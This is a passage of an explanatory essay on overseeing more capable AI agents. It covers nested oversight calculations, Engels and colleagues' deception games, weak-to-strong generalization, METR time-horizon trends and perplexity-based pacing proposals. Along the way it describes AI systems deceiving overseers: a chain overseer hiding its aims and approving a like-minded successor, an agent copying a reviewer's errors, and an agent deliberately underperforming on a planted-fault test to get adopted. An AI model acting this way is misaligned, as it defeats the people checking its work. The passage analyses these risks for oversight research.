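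Engels and colleagues recommend oversight methods in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from being more capable. For the hospital, restoring a backup on a spare machine probably meets this standard, because even a clever agent can't easily make missing records appear. Reading the agent's arguments for a step probably doesn't, because a more capable agent can write more convincing arguments.

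### Using each generation to check the next

If the gap is too wide for one check, the overseer could cross it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly more capable one. If the new model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on.

Every stage has to succeed. If each of ten stages is 95% reliable and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance overall, each stage would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

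Adding stages can still help, because it makes the gap at each stage smaller. In the simplest version of the model, both slopes are 1. Let Δ be the whole gap in general ability, n the number of stages, and A the overseer's rating advantage over an equally capable agent. The chance that every stage succeeds is then

[1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

For a gap of 1,200 points and an advantage of 600, the formula gives these results:

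| Stages | Gap at each stage | Chance that one stage succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 600 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 400 | 76% | 44% |
| 7 | 171 | 92% | 57% |
| 10 | 120 | 94% | 54% |
| 20 | 60 | 96% | 42% |

Seven stages are best here. This overseer would fail about 3% of the time even against an equally capable agent, so beyond seven stages the smaller gaps no longer make up for the extra chances to fail. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable agent, dividing the gap only lowers the chance of success. For a gap of 400 points, one stage would succeed 9% of the time and two stages 6%.

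Engels and colleagues used their measured slopes to estimate how well nested oversight would work in each game, with the best number of stages, when the final agent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Agent | 10.0% |
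| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate looks much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows. A 10% success rate would be far too low for the hospital, which needed to catch 58% of harmful plans when only 2% of its plans were harmful.

These estimates are rough. The researchers told the models to deceive the overseer, whereas a real agent might have learned to do so in training. The backdoors were also often obvious to people. The method is more useful than the percentages because a developer could use it to measure the slopes again with current models and more realistic tasks.

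The calculation also leaves out the danger that an overseer may be untrustworthy. Suppose the third model in a chain hides its aims and passes its check. It then oversees the fourth, and may approve a model that shares those aims. If it does, the later checks would be worthless, however capable the overseers were.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a different response to the gap, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on answers supplied by a weak one, to see whether the student would do more than copy its teacher. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap recovered:

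share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best score is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. With GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, the best method tested recovered nearly 80% of the gap on a set of language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

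The result was encouraging for training because it suggested that a strong model may already be able to do a task and need only a rough indication of what people want. But it doesn't mean the teacher can check the student. Suppose the teacher and student in the example answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 50, only the student is right on 25, only the teacher is right on 10, and both are wrong on 15. The teacher disagrees with the student on 35 questions and can't tell which 25 of them the student got right. If it rejects every answer it disagrees with, it rejects those 25 correct answers and still accepts the 15 that both got wrong.

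The researchers knew the student was better only because they had the correct answers. A hospital whose agent had learned from the reviewer's judgments would not have those answers, and the agent might have learned to repeat the reviewer's mistakes, like the human simulator in the diamond vault example.

In a 2025 study of models' shared mistakes, Goel and colleagues found that student models gained more from weaker teachers when the two had different knowledge. If models' mistakes keep becoming more similar as the models improve, a strong student may gain less from a teacher that is only slightly weaker.

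### How quickly agents are improving

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

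At the newer rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Suppose a reviewer needs one hour to check every ten hours of work. A 27-hour task would take 2.7 hours to check. If the trend continued, the corresponding task a year later would be about 270 hours long and take 27 hours to check.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

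Progress on real work may also be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are often messier than benchmark tasks, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can plan for 27 hours there. But even a 40-fold difference would give the overseer only about 19 more months if performance on real work improved at METR's rate, though Naam argues that it is improving more slowly.

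### Whether oversight can keep pace

A time horizon measures only the agent's capability, but the capability gap also depends on the overseer, who can use better AI helpers as they become available. Much of the disagreement about the future of oversight is about whether those helpers will improve quickly enough.

Paul Christiano is doubtful about existing methods. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a 1 in 3 chance that developers would build superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if they did not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixing reward hacking and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.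 The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while improving one another.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a similar plan in *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. He reports that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, and he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He doesn't think any lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

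Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes it is possible to build AI safely and opposes a complete pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with help from AI systems.

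In three of Engels and colleagues' four games, overseers gained more from general ability than agents did. But oversight often requires judgment, and models are improving less at judgment than on tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can reward a model for code that passes tests more easily than for correctly predicting that nurses will misread a screen. AI helpers may therefore improve fastest on the parts of a plan that were already easiest to check.

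### Limiting the gap

If oversight can't keep pace, developers could slow the agents' progress. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

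According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. A hospital using such an AI might get excellent plans, but its reviewer would be approving them without understanding them well enough to check them.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, developers test it on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, then

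loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower scores are better, so an agreement could forbid companies from training models to below a certain perplexity until their monitoring improves.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so his company would be subject to any such limit. His main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI:

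| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the measure, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A change in training might make a model's loss worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

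His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. This shift towards reinforcement learning could make an overseer's job harder, because the agent would become both more capable and less trustworthy.

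A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rises 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws, but they would also limit research into better training methods, because companies could otherwise accumulate unused improvements and catch up quickly once the limit loosened.

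Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion test is the most relevant to an overseer because its result depends on both the agent and the monitor. A company could pass it either by improving the monitor or by holding back the agent.

The hospital could set a similar limit for itself. Before switching to a newer agent, it could repeat its planted-fault test with the newer agent planting the faults. If the reviewer catches too few, the hospital should keep the older agent or improve its checks first. A high catch rate would be less conclusive than a low one, because an agent that wanted to be adopted could hide the faults badly on purpose.
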